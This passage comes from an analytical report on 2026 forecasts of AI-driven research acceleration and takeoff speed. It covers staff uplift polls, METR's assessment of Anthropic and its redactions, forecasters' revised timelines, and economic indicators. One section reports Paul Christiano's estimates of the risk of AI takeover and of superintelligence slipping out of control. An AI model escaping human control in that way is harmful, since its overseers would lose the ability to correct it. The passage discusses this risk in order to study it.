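The March poll had a much larger sample but some of the same problems. It was informal, run on the company's chat system and open to anyone who wanted to answer, with fixed options and an example that mentioned an uplift of 1.25. Anthropic said the true uplift was probably somewhat lower than four.

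Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that it was unclear what "4x more productive" meant. A given week's work might take employees four times as long without AI, but some of that work is worth doing only because AI makes it quick. He preferred to ask how much faster everyone would have to work, without AI, for the company to be equally well off. His best guess was a factor of 1.55, with low confidence.

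He also worked out what an uplift means for AI progress as a whole. He credits about two thirds of progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs, and assumes that the first part speeds up with labour uplift U raised to a power a, while the supply of chips for experiments stays the same:

progress speed-up = ⅔ · Uᵃ + ⅓

His best guess for a is 0.55, though he considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible.

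| Labour uplift | Progress speed-up if a = 0.3 | If a = 0.55 | If a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55, Greenblatt's guess | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 4, the March poll | 1.3 | 1.75 | 2.1 |
| 40 | 2.3 | 5.4 | 9.2 |

Anthropic's system card estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift of about 40, roughly ten times what the company had observed. Greenblatt thought that an uplift of about 5 would be enough, and that the AI Futures Project's model would require about 8. Anthropic's figure fits his formula only if a is about 0.25, which would mean that extra labour is worth little without more chips. Greenblatt does not trust the formula for uplifts above about 30, but the gap between the estimates is too wide for that to explain. Anthropic was judging how close it was to a dangerous acceleration with an unpublished model that was much more reassuring than the public ones.

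### Was Mythos an acceleration?

Mythos Preview also started a debate about whether AI progress as a whole had sped up. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses a different set of tests, Mythos Preview was about six months of normal progress ahead of Opus 4.6, which had come out only two months earlier. Anthropic estimated that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before if the faster trend began with Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6, though the second figure depends almost entirely on one model.

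Todd considered four explanations:

- The result was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up with its rivals.
- Anthropic had used an unusually large amount of computation to train Mythos, which it could not keep increasing at that rate.
- Models were learning general skills, such as planning, that would make progress on long tasks speed up from then on.
- AI was already making Anthropic's researchers so productive that they progressed about three times as fast.

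He found the first two most plausible. When Naam converted Anthropic's scores to the public scale to compare them with OpenAI's and Google's, Mythos Preview was roughly on the industry's trend. An uplift of about 1.6, which Todd thought more realistic than 4, would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic said that the gains it could identify came from its human researchers working without much help from AI, but that it could not publish the details.

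Greenblatt also objected to Anthropic's argument that even if AI had caused the jump, the AI responsible would have been an earlier model, not Mythos Preview. He thought this was backwards, because if a weaker model could cause a large acceleration, a stronger model should cause a larger one.

Later results mostly support the view that Mythos was a one-off. Anthropic announced Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview, and it was back on the old trend, though it came too soon to have benefited much from Mythos. On Epoch AI's index, the best models kept improving at a steady pace through the summer. On research tasks, however, TasteVal's faster trend began with an OpenAI model four months before Mythos Preview, so one unusually large training run at Anthropic can't explain it. Progress on tasks that resemble AI research may have sped up even though average progress across many benchmarks did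 not.

### Greenblatt's and Cotra's revisions

In August 2025 Greenblatt saw no large jump in GPT-5. By spring 2026 his median for the full automation of AI research was early 2031, about two years earlier than his estimate after GPT-5, and he gave a 25 percent chance that it would happen by about mid-2028. He cited faster progress, more help from AI with that progress, and an earlier start to the period in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. After thinking about his dates more carefully, he later pushed them back slightly and said his numbers were not very stable.

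Greenblatt also said in advance how the uplift dispute could change his forecasts. In April 2026 his median for an Automated Coder was four years away, and his median for AI that matches people at AI research was five. If he came to believe that Anthropic's staff really were four times as productive, those medians would fall to about 1.3 and 2.5 years. His timelines would be much shorter, but the gap between the two milestones would stay at about a year, so he would expect that part of the takeoff to last about as long as before. Most of the shift would come from learning that models were already closer to automating research than he had thought, rather than from expecting faster progress from the same starting point.

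Cotra's revision after METR tested Opus 4.6 was narrower, covering only her forecast of AI's time horizons at the end of 2026. Greenblatt wanted an independent organisation to interview or survey AI companies' staff about uplift, since Anthropic's own poll could not settle the question. That autumn METR got unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

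## METR's assessment of Anthropic and the revisions of November 2026

For most of 2026, people outside the AI companies could judge whether AI was speeding up AI research only from staff surveys, public benchmarks and public records. In August, METR researchers examined whether language models had raised the rate of published discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms, but published records leave out whatever companies keep secret. METR's report of 5 November drew on one company's private data, and several well-known forecasters changed their predictions within two weeks.

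### The sceptical case in September

At the end of September, the futurist Ramez Naam had set out a detailed case against an intelligence explosion in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026). He saw no sign of runaway acceleration, and estimated that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He accepted that AI was already helping to improve AI and was superhuman at some narrow tasks. But he thought real research was much harder than benchmarks suggested, and that companies had to spend exponentially more to keep up the same pace. They might need better AI just to stop progress from slowing down.

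Naam estimated the feedback at 10 to 20 percent of the necessary strength. In July, Cunningham and colleagues had put it at about 60 percent, using engineers' reports of their own speed. Because these estimates are so far apart, better data could easily change the argument, as Naam acknowledged. He also noted that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

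METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that the data covered models Anthropic had never released, though METR did not ask to try those models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected. METR controlled the methods and conclusions, while Anthropic decided which private information METR could publish.

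Most of the METR team judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Such tasks have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR said it would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times.

### The doubled pace

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR could date unreleased models by when most employees got access, which put them on the same timeline as public models. It then compared how fast scores had risen before and after October 2025.

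| Analysis | Growth since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic made nearly two years of its earlier progress in one year. The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes mainly from changing an assumption about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A ratio of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. Anthropic's benchmarks were also becoming saturated, meaning that the best models got nearly everything right and the tests could barely distinguish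 between them. As a result, the newest models, which matter most for measuring acceleration, have some of the least reliable scores.

The earlier period may also be a poor baseline, because Anthropic's relatively slow progress before late 2025 makes the later rise look larger. Adding other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. The AECI may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, in which case the true acceleration is smaller than 1.9. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' scores are misleading.

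*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview from earlier in the year, had raised the opposite worry, that Anthropic might optimise its models for its own internal tests. But tuning every model to the same degree would raise all the scores without making them rise faster, so tuning could create a false acceleration only if Anthropic had done more of it after October 2025 than before.

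The same analysis suggested that Mythos was a temporary jump from an unusually large training run. Todd had also found that plausible, and the data on public models alone were still consistent with it, but the internal models count against it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the estimated acceleration rose from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card to 1.9 once METR included the newest internal models. If Mythos had been a one-off, new models should have pulled the estimate down. Epoch AI's index may still have shown a steady pace in September because it covers only public models.

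The index does not measure open-ended work, and METR said it was uncertain how the scores relate to real-world ability. Anthropic's models could therefore be improving twice as fast at coding and mathematics but much more slowly at choosing what to research.

### How much of it AI caused

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, though that figure is a subjective guess.

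The interviews suggest how AI might have had this effect. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the largest cause of the speed-up. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of it came from AI. In informal Slack polls, answered with emoji, staff reported on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The typical answer had been 2 times in February and 4 times in March, so reported uplift had at least tripled in seven months.

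The public data can't confirm METR's account of the causes. If hiring or a run of good ideas started the acceleration and AI later took over as the main cause, the overall pace could have stayed at about twice the old rate. Growth in the AECI would look the same if AI had played no part. METR's reasons for crediting AI are in the redacted evidence, as Cotra (2026) confirms in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

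METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". The acceleration therefore came mostly from people working with AI, long before full automation. In May METR had criticised Anthropic's risk report for ignoring the possibility of such acceleration before full automation.

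According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This is weaker evidence against a compute bottleneck than it may seem, because economists who expect one are mostly thinking of a research workforce that grows hundreds of times larger while its supply of chips stays the same. A company whose pace of progress has only doubled, and which is still buying chips, might not have reached that limit. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't see which ones METR considered.

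### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, and said readers had to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal.

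Publishing the redacted evidence might not settle the matter, because METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, said he had reached many of the same conclusions and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the information was commercially sensitive.

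Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, was more suspicious. He described the report as commissioned by Anthropic and noted that it came out shortly before the company sold shares to the public. Anthropic did invite METR in, but METR takes no payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR did accept free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

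Evidence of fast progress could help a company sell shares, but it also drew attention to a danger. In September, Amodei had called on the industry to slow down, but his company was now reported to be speeding up.

METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during or before the work, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict checked this person's contributions. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. The check would have revealed little about the pace of progress, but its cancellation shows how much control Anthropic had over the assessment.

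These facts are reasons to trust the 80 percent figure less than the 1.9. Anyone can dispute the AECI, since METR described the measurement and its alternatives, but the 80 percent figure for AI's share depends on METR's judgment of evidence that Anthropic would not release.

### Anthropic's own threshold

The factor of two matters to Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, uses the same number. According to Cotra's summary of the version that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic reaches the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating research, not from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

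In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below a twofold speedup. The company thought this more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall speedup was more than twofold. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

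In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the main assessment, METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Earlier that week, Anthropic had told investors in its share sale document that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it.

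Her reading is reasonable but uncertain, because METR and the policy use different baselines. The policy compares today's pace with the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much, while METR compares it with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, a period that included a slow stretch for Anthropic. If the company had progressed faster at some earlier time, twice METR's baseline would fall short of the policy's threshold.

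### From a doubled pace to tenfold labour uplift

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes far more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra estimated the necessary labour uplift in three steps:

1. She assumes that AI leaves the growth of training compute alone, so better algorithms must supply the whole increase in effective compute. If algorithms normally supply a share s of progress, they must now improve 1 + 1/s times as fast. That is 3 times if s is a half, and 2.5 times if s is two thirds. She allows for a range of 2 to 3, because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.
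2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. She assumes that the two are about equally important, so that progress rises with the square root of labour. AI must therefore speed up labour by the square of the first figure, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Good ideas get harder to find, and a company that finds them faster uses up the easy ones sooner. Ordinary hiring was enough to sustain the old pace but not the new one. After several months at the faster pace, each improvement needs more labour than it otherwise would, so she raises her estimate to about 10.

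Figures from earlier estimates illustrate the last step. Suppose algorithmic efficiency normally triples each year but has improved at 2.5 times that rate for the past six months, and returns to software research are 1.2, Forethought's median. Software is then about 2.3 times better than it would have been at the normal rate, and finding the next improvement takes about twice as much labour, which raises the required uplift from 6 to about 12. If the faster pace had lasted only three months, it would be about 9.

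Cotra's 10 is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported, and she calls the match surprisingly good. It is less impressive than it looks, because her answer could easily have been 5 or 20 under slightly different assumptions, and METR's trials had already shown that people overestimate how much AI helps them. Greenblatt's formula from the spring, with his best guess for the value of extra labour, implies that a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI would need an uplift of only about 4, partly because the formula leaves out Cotra's third step.

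An uplift of 10 is also a bigger change than a tenfold increase in staff. Cotra compares it to putting researchers in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. Ten times as many people would get in each other's way, and she doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped up Anthropic's research this much.

If Cotra is even roughly right, Anthropic's earlier warning system was badly calibrated. In April, its system card for Mythos Preview estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift of about 40. The company seems to have nearly doubled its pace with an uplift of about 10, or perhaps much less. At the start of 2026, *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up of research engineers at about 1.4, rising to 1.6 at OpenAI and Anthropic by spring. Even the low estimate of 4 would be a very large increase in half a year.

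Cotra thinks the process could feed on itself, and the subtitle of her essay gives superintelligence within a year as the naive extrapolation. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, suggests that a twofold speed-up this year may soon become fourfold and then eightfold. Cotra's own third step shows that this is not automatic, because the uplift has to keep growing just to hold the pace at double, and grow faster still for the pace to double again. Linch also argues that a single, permanent doubling would be enough for superhuman AI as early as 2028 or 2029.

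### The AI Futures Project reverses itself

The largest published revision came five days after METR's report. In August Kokotajlo and Lifland had judged that events were running somewhat behind the scenario in *AI 2027*, but in November the group calculated that progress was about five months ahead of it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's figures to mean that AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate, since 80 percent of an increase of 0.9 is about 0.7. Even the most aggressive version of their forecast from less than three months before, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up that large by November.

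Kokotajlo and his coauthors now all think a Superhuman AI Researcher, which would make a company's human researchers unnecessary, will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028. They said the METR report was the biggest single reason for the change.

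They compared six ways of estimating when the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive:

| Method | Date | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | Assumes no further acceleration |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 | Staff may overestimate their uplift |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much research AI leads | Late 2027 | Leaves out the speed-up from automation |
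| Extend the growth in research uplift per point on the ECI | July or December 2027 | Depends on how much AI was helping a year ago |
| A simple model by Davidson | Some time in 2027 | Assumes a software explosion happens |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 | Relies on unusual simulations |

Most of the dates fall within about a year of one another, but the six are not independent evidence, because several methods use the same figures from Anthropic and the same people chose the settings. The third method also depends on the subjective line between Anthropic's automation levels. Todd extended the same figures and got a similar answer, with Claude leading research at Anthropic by mid-2027 and close to full automation at the end of that year.

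The February date is the least reliable. The group got it by discarding every simulation that did not show a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, which leaves fewer than 4 percent of them in Kokotajlo's version. When an event is that unlikely under a model, the model may be wrong, in which case the few simulations that happened to match are a poor guide to what comes next. Also requiring that AI was already speeding up progress 1.2-fold in May gave a later date, because it ruled out some of the fastest-growing simulations. The group looked for a mistake in the model but reached no strong conclusion. It said it had published quickly because of the urgency, and that errors were possible.

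The straight-line extrapolation is the better argument because it doesn't require an intelligence explosion. But it assumes that AI's research taste will keep improving at its recent pace, that taste is the main remaining obstacle, and that companies can measure the kind of taste AI would need to fully replace human researchers.

The update changes the expected speed of takeoff as well as the dates. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives during 2027 and AI that beats top experts at almost everything has about an even chance of arriving before 2028, the second will often follow the first within months. That is close to the pace in *AI 2027*, which the group had moved away from in December 2025.

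### Christiano and Greenblatt

Christiano, who had argued against Yudkowsky that takeoff would be gradual, told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if AI developers did not slow down. He meant systems so much better than people at almost everything that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling them. Patel's summary describes them as powerful enough to overthrow the government. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself.

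He put the risk of AI taking over in the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly above 10 percent if companies went ahead at full speed without precautions that would slow them. Christiano thinks companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he warns, China could steal a superintelligence partway through an intelligence explosion, and the companies would find it very hard to slow down even if their models were going wrong.

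Christiano's one-in-three estimate is hard to compare with his older ones. In the debate with Yudkowsky he put the probability of a fast takeoff at 30 percent and later at 40 to 50 percent, but he measured speed by economic growth and did not tie those estimates to a year. The new forecast is mainly about a date, but it also requires a fast takeoff, since AI in November 2026 still could not replace Anthropic's researchers and would have to far surpass them within 12 months. He said the danger had gone from hypothetical to severe and had been on his mind especially in the previous few weeks.

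Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026. METR's figures imply 1.7 times, an increase two to five times as large as he had predicted. He had already become more confident of early automation. In the spring, Redwood Research published an estimate that AI research had a just under 30 percent chance of being fully automated by the end of 2028, up from about 15 percent.

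Greenblatt had also said in April how much his forecasts would change if he came to believe that AI had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. He thought this very unlikely at the time, according to Redwood Research. By his formula, METR's estimate implies an uplift of about that size. If the intervals he gave for that case are counted from November, the Automated Coder arrives in early 2028 and AI that matches people at AI research in spring 2029. Both dates are later than the AI Futures Project's new ones, but about two years earlier than his April medians.

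### Who moved little

Mowshowitz made only minor revisions because he had already made major ones and thought the report confirmed what the companies had been saying. Six weeks before the report, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. He was surprised that the report surprised so many people, including METR's own team, which had not expected a substantial acceleration.

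Mowshowitz also thinks that some of the people revising their forecasts have gone too far. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50 percent, though not far below, and worries that others now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher existed at the end of 2028. He argues that past data are noisy, and that small differences in how quickly progress accelerates can greatly change when an exponential process reaches a given point. For example, adding a single condition on the pace in May was enough to change the AI Futures Project's median.

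Patel, who had changed his mind mainly because of AI's results in mathematics, cited the METR report as further evidence. When Erdil debated Kokotajlo at the end of the month, he still thought a software-driven explosion was unlikely within three years.

Two weeks after METR's report, Naam still argued that forecasts of imminent superintelligence did not fit the data from inside OpenAI and Google. The original *AI 2027* scenario implied that AI would reliably finish tasks more than 110 times as long as those companies' agents did. He accepted that METR had found AI speeding up progress at Anthropic, but called it irresponsible for the company to redact the most compelling evidence while saying it was close to a dangerous threshold.

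Naam's data and METR's are compatible. They come from different companies, and Naam looks at how long a task an agent can finish alone, while METR looks at how quickly models improve. A researcher who can trust agents only with 15-minute tasks may still assign hundreds of them a day, and so test many more ideas than before. Naam's evidence is stronger against the next step, in which AI runs the research by itself. None of the forecasters who changed their forecasts in November had public evidence that AI could do that, and most relied on how quickly it was getting closer.

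## Whether a slow takeoff is already under way

After METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, many forecasters expected a takeoff to start soon, but some people think a slow one started years ago. In forum discussions of the 2018 debate, they point out that AI is already better than most people in some areas and speeds up programming and mathematics, although it still fails at much ordinary office work. Most earlier writers had expected a takeoff to follow the moment when AI became generally intelligent. If abilities arrive unevenly, there may be no such moment, and a takeoff could begin without one.

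Economists have made narrower claims. In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, said a productivity "liftoff" had begun (*One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, 2026). He thinks heavy early investment in a new technology hides its benefits for a while, and that AI's benefits are now appearing. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, answered that AI was everywhere except in the economic data. That September, in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) agreed with technologists that an explosion in AI capabilities was already happening. But they thought economic growth above 10 percent a year was extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and considered 4 to 5 percent more reasonable.

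A takeoff is usually said to begin at roughly human-level AI, so in that sense it can't have started yet. Mowshowitz wrote in November that recursive self-improvement has no single starting moment, but that it is still useful to speak of a point when it has clearly begun in earnest, with people increasingly out of the loop. He treated that point as still to come. The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as a takeoff.

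### Output and productivity

By Christiano's test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. In October 2026 the IMF put world growth at 3.5 percent for 2025 and forecast 3.1 percent for 2026 and 3.4 percent for 2027 (后, 2026, *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃*). At 3.1 percent a year, output takes about 23 years to double.

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). But quarterly growth had swung between 0.1 and 4 percent during 2025, as Brown (2026) shows in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, reported a running estimate of 2.9 percent growth for the fourth quarter.

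Productivity shows a similar pattern. Output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026), but by only 2.1 percent over the whole year (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). The full-year figure is below the roughly 3 percent a year of the computer boom around 2000 (Frey, *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), concludes that AI's effect on productivity is small so far and that the recent pickup probably comes from factors older than generative AI.

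AI has also raised growth through investment, because building a data centre adds to output during construction, whether or not anyone later finds the AI useful. The IMF describes AI investment as a boost to demand, and says it is not yet clear whether the investment will also raise productivity.

None of these figures can settle Christiano's test, which depends on whether output doubles over four years before it doubles in a single year, because neither has happened. For output to double in the four years from the end of 2025, it would have to grow by about 25 percent in each of the three years after 2026.

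Even very disruptive AI might not meet the test. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, describes an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and American growth reaches 15 percent a year. At that rate, output would double in about five years.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* looks for earlier signs in 12 American statistics. For each one, the lab fits a trend to data up to 2019, simulates what would have happened if the trend had gone flat in 2010, and compares recent values with the simulations. A value above 95 percent of the simulations counts as strong evidence of takeoff, and one above 80 percent as mild evidence.

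| Evidence of takeoff | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Computing equipment's share of all equipment; software's share of software and research assets; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Output growth; two measures of productivity growth; real interest rates; energy use; two measures of how much of a product's price goes to capital along its supply chain |

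The lab sees no decisive evidence of takeoff. Both strong indicators had been rising for years before generative AI. The comparison assumes that trends stopped in 2010, so the continuation of an old trend can count as strong evidence. The statistics that would directly show faster growth are all neutral. Brynjolfsson's claim is compatible with this, since productivity growth can double and still be far from explosive.

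### Revenue, chips and data centres

The AI industry itself has grown much faster. Todd calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, not counting Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing fast enough to increase eightfold in a year.

Part of that acceleration comes from adding together two companies that grow at different rates. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. If a company with 80 percent of revenue grows 3.5-fold a year and one with 20 percent grows tenfold, their total grows 4.8-fold in the first year and 6.2-fold in the next, even though neither company's growth has sped up. Todd did not know whether Anthropic could keep growing tenfold once it could no longer take customers from OpenAI.

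He also watched the price of renting chips, which had usually fallen by about 30 percent a year as chips improved. In the four months before he wrote, it rose by 30 percent. An Nvidia H100 chip rented for about $2 an hour and could, by his estimate, run about ten AI workers at GPT-5's level. If one of those workers could replace a remote employee, he thought, the price could rise toward a typical American office wage of $50 an hour. The recent increase fits what he would expect early in a takeoff, but a chip shortage during an ordinary boom would have the same effect. Demand for chips has also spread to other countries, and the IMF expects South Korea's economy to grow by 3.3 percent in 2026, largely because of foreign demand for its semiconductors.

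Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta planned to spend roughly 0.7 percent of world output in 2026, if that output is about $120 trillion. The optimal share in Epoch AI's GATE model is 10 percent or more. Fortune (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs found investment in AI hardware rising faster than investment in computers had at the same stage of the 1990s boom. But companies seemed to be reorganising their work more slowly than in the 1990s, when the industries that reorganised most gained most. Carollo and colleagues found that most American firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

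### When revenue would show up in total output

A small industry that grows several-fold a year can stay invisible in national statistics until shortly before it dominates them. Suppose that AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 is 0.1 percent of world output, or about $120 billion a year, and that the rest of the economy grows by 3 percent a year. Counting all the new revenue as extra output gives these growth rates for the world economy:

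| Year | AI revenue grows 3.2-fold a year, as in 2024 | 4.7-fold, as in 2025 | 8-fold, as in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3.2 percent | 3.4 percent | 3.7 percent |
| 2028 | 3.7 percent | 4.7 percent | 8.4 percent |
| 2029 | 5.1 percent | 10 percent | 43 percent |
| 2030 | 9.3 percent | 35 percent | 226 percent |

The extra growth in 2027 would be too small to notice, because world growth already varies by a few tenths of a point from year to year. It would become obvious in 2028 at the two faster rates and in 2029 at the slowest. Halving the assumed starting point would delay everything by only four to seven months.

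The later rows are not forecasts. Revenue growth would slow long before 2030 if companies ran short of chips or customers, and Jones's weak links would hold back the rest of the economy. Not all AI revenue adds to output, because some of it replaces spending on human workers. But customers may gain more from AI than they pay for it, which the table leaves out.

### Years of progress in a year

One way to test for a slow takeoff is to measure how many years of capability progress, at the earlier pace, AI now makes in one calendar year. The figure is almost two for both the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizons when compared with their older, slower trends. METR reports a similar figure for Anthropic, but measures it against a later baseline.

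Multiplying the two speed-ups would suggest that Anthropic now makes more than three years of pre-2024 progress in a year. That is probably too high, because METR's baseline included a slow period for the company. Two years of progress in one is still a large change, but Forethought treated three years in one as the lower threshold for a software intelligence explosion. Most of the evidence also comes from work that a computer can check.

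In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) proposed applying the same measure to physical technology. She asked readers to imagine that in 2028 AI could do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and to estimate how many years of progress, at the average pace of the past 20 years, those fields would then make each year. She suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect AGI very soon but would give a low estimate, meaning they expect a slow takeoff.

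### Young workers in exposed jobs

If AI were replacing people on a large scale, employment should fall first in the jobs it does best. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (Hamel and Zanini, 2026) describes research that found employment fell 16 percent between 2022 and 2025 among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, such as software engineering and customer service. Employment of experienced workers in those occupations stayed stable. The researchers attributed the fall to AI, which can do many entry-level tasks.

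A 2026 study led by Morgan Frank of the University of Pittsburgh casts doubt on part of that explanation. Hiring for these jobs began to weaken early in 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and nearly half of the 16 percent decline had happened by June 2023. Few companies could have reorganised their work around chatbots by then. AI may still explain much of the later decline, and Carollo and colleagues accept that it is having some effect on early-career workers.

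The effect is small compared with what a takeoff would bring. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed by 2030, and labour's share of national income falls from 60 to 45 percent.

### Accepting the figures and denying a takeoff

Someone can accept all these figures and still see only a large technological boom. The economist Diane Coyle compares AI with broadband in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 3 December 2026). Broadband added about one percentage point to American growth in the late 1990s, taking it to around 5 percent a year. She argues that economists have studied how AI might raise productivity but have seldom asked what people will want the extra output for. Growth comes from meeting needs, and she thinks a technology changes the economy only if it offers new ways to meet them.

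Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, argued that inefficient sectors tend to become a larger part of the economy because other sectors get cheaper as they improve. Many of these inefficient sectors depend on government and will adopt AI slowly. AI could therefore succeed in software and still leave most of the economy largely unchanged.

Narayanan disputes the link between automation and faster progress even inside the AI companies. He accepted Anthropic's September figures on how much of its research AI now leads, but denied that they meant an intelligence explosion was close. People can delegate a task without automating it, automate every task without automating the whole process, and speed up the process without making progress faster. He wrote that many software teams already have AI write nearly all their code, but that they release products only moderately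 faster and it isn't clear that users are better off. He expects people to keep doing the work that falls between tasks and that nobody can specify well enough to hand over.

In a November report, METR attributed most of the faster progress at Anthropic to AI. This finding weakened one step of this argument but did not settle the later steps.

### A slow start and a fast finish

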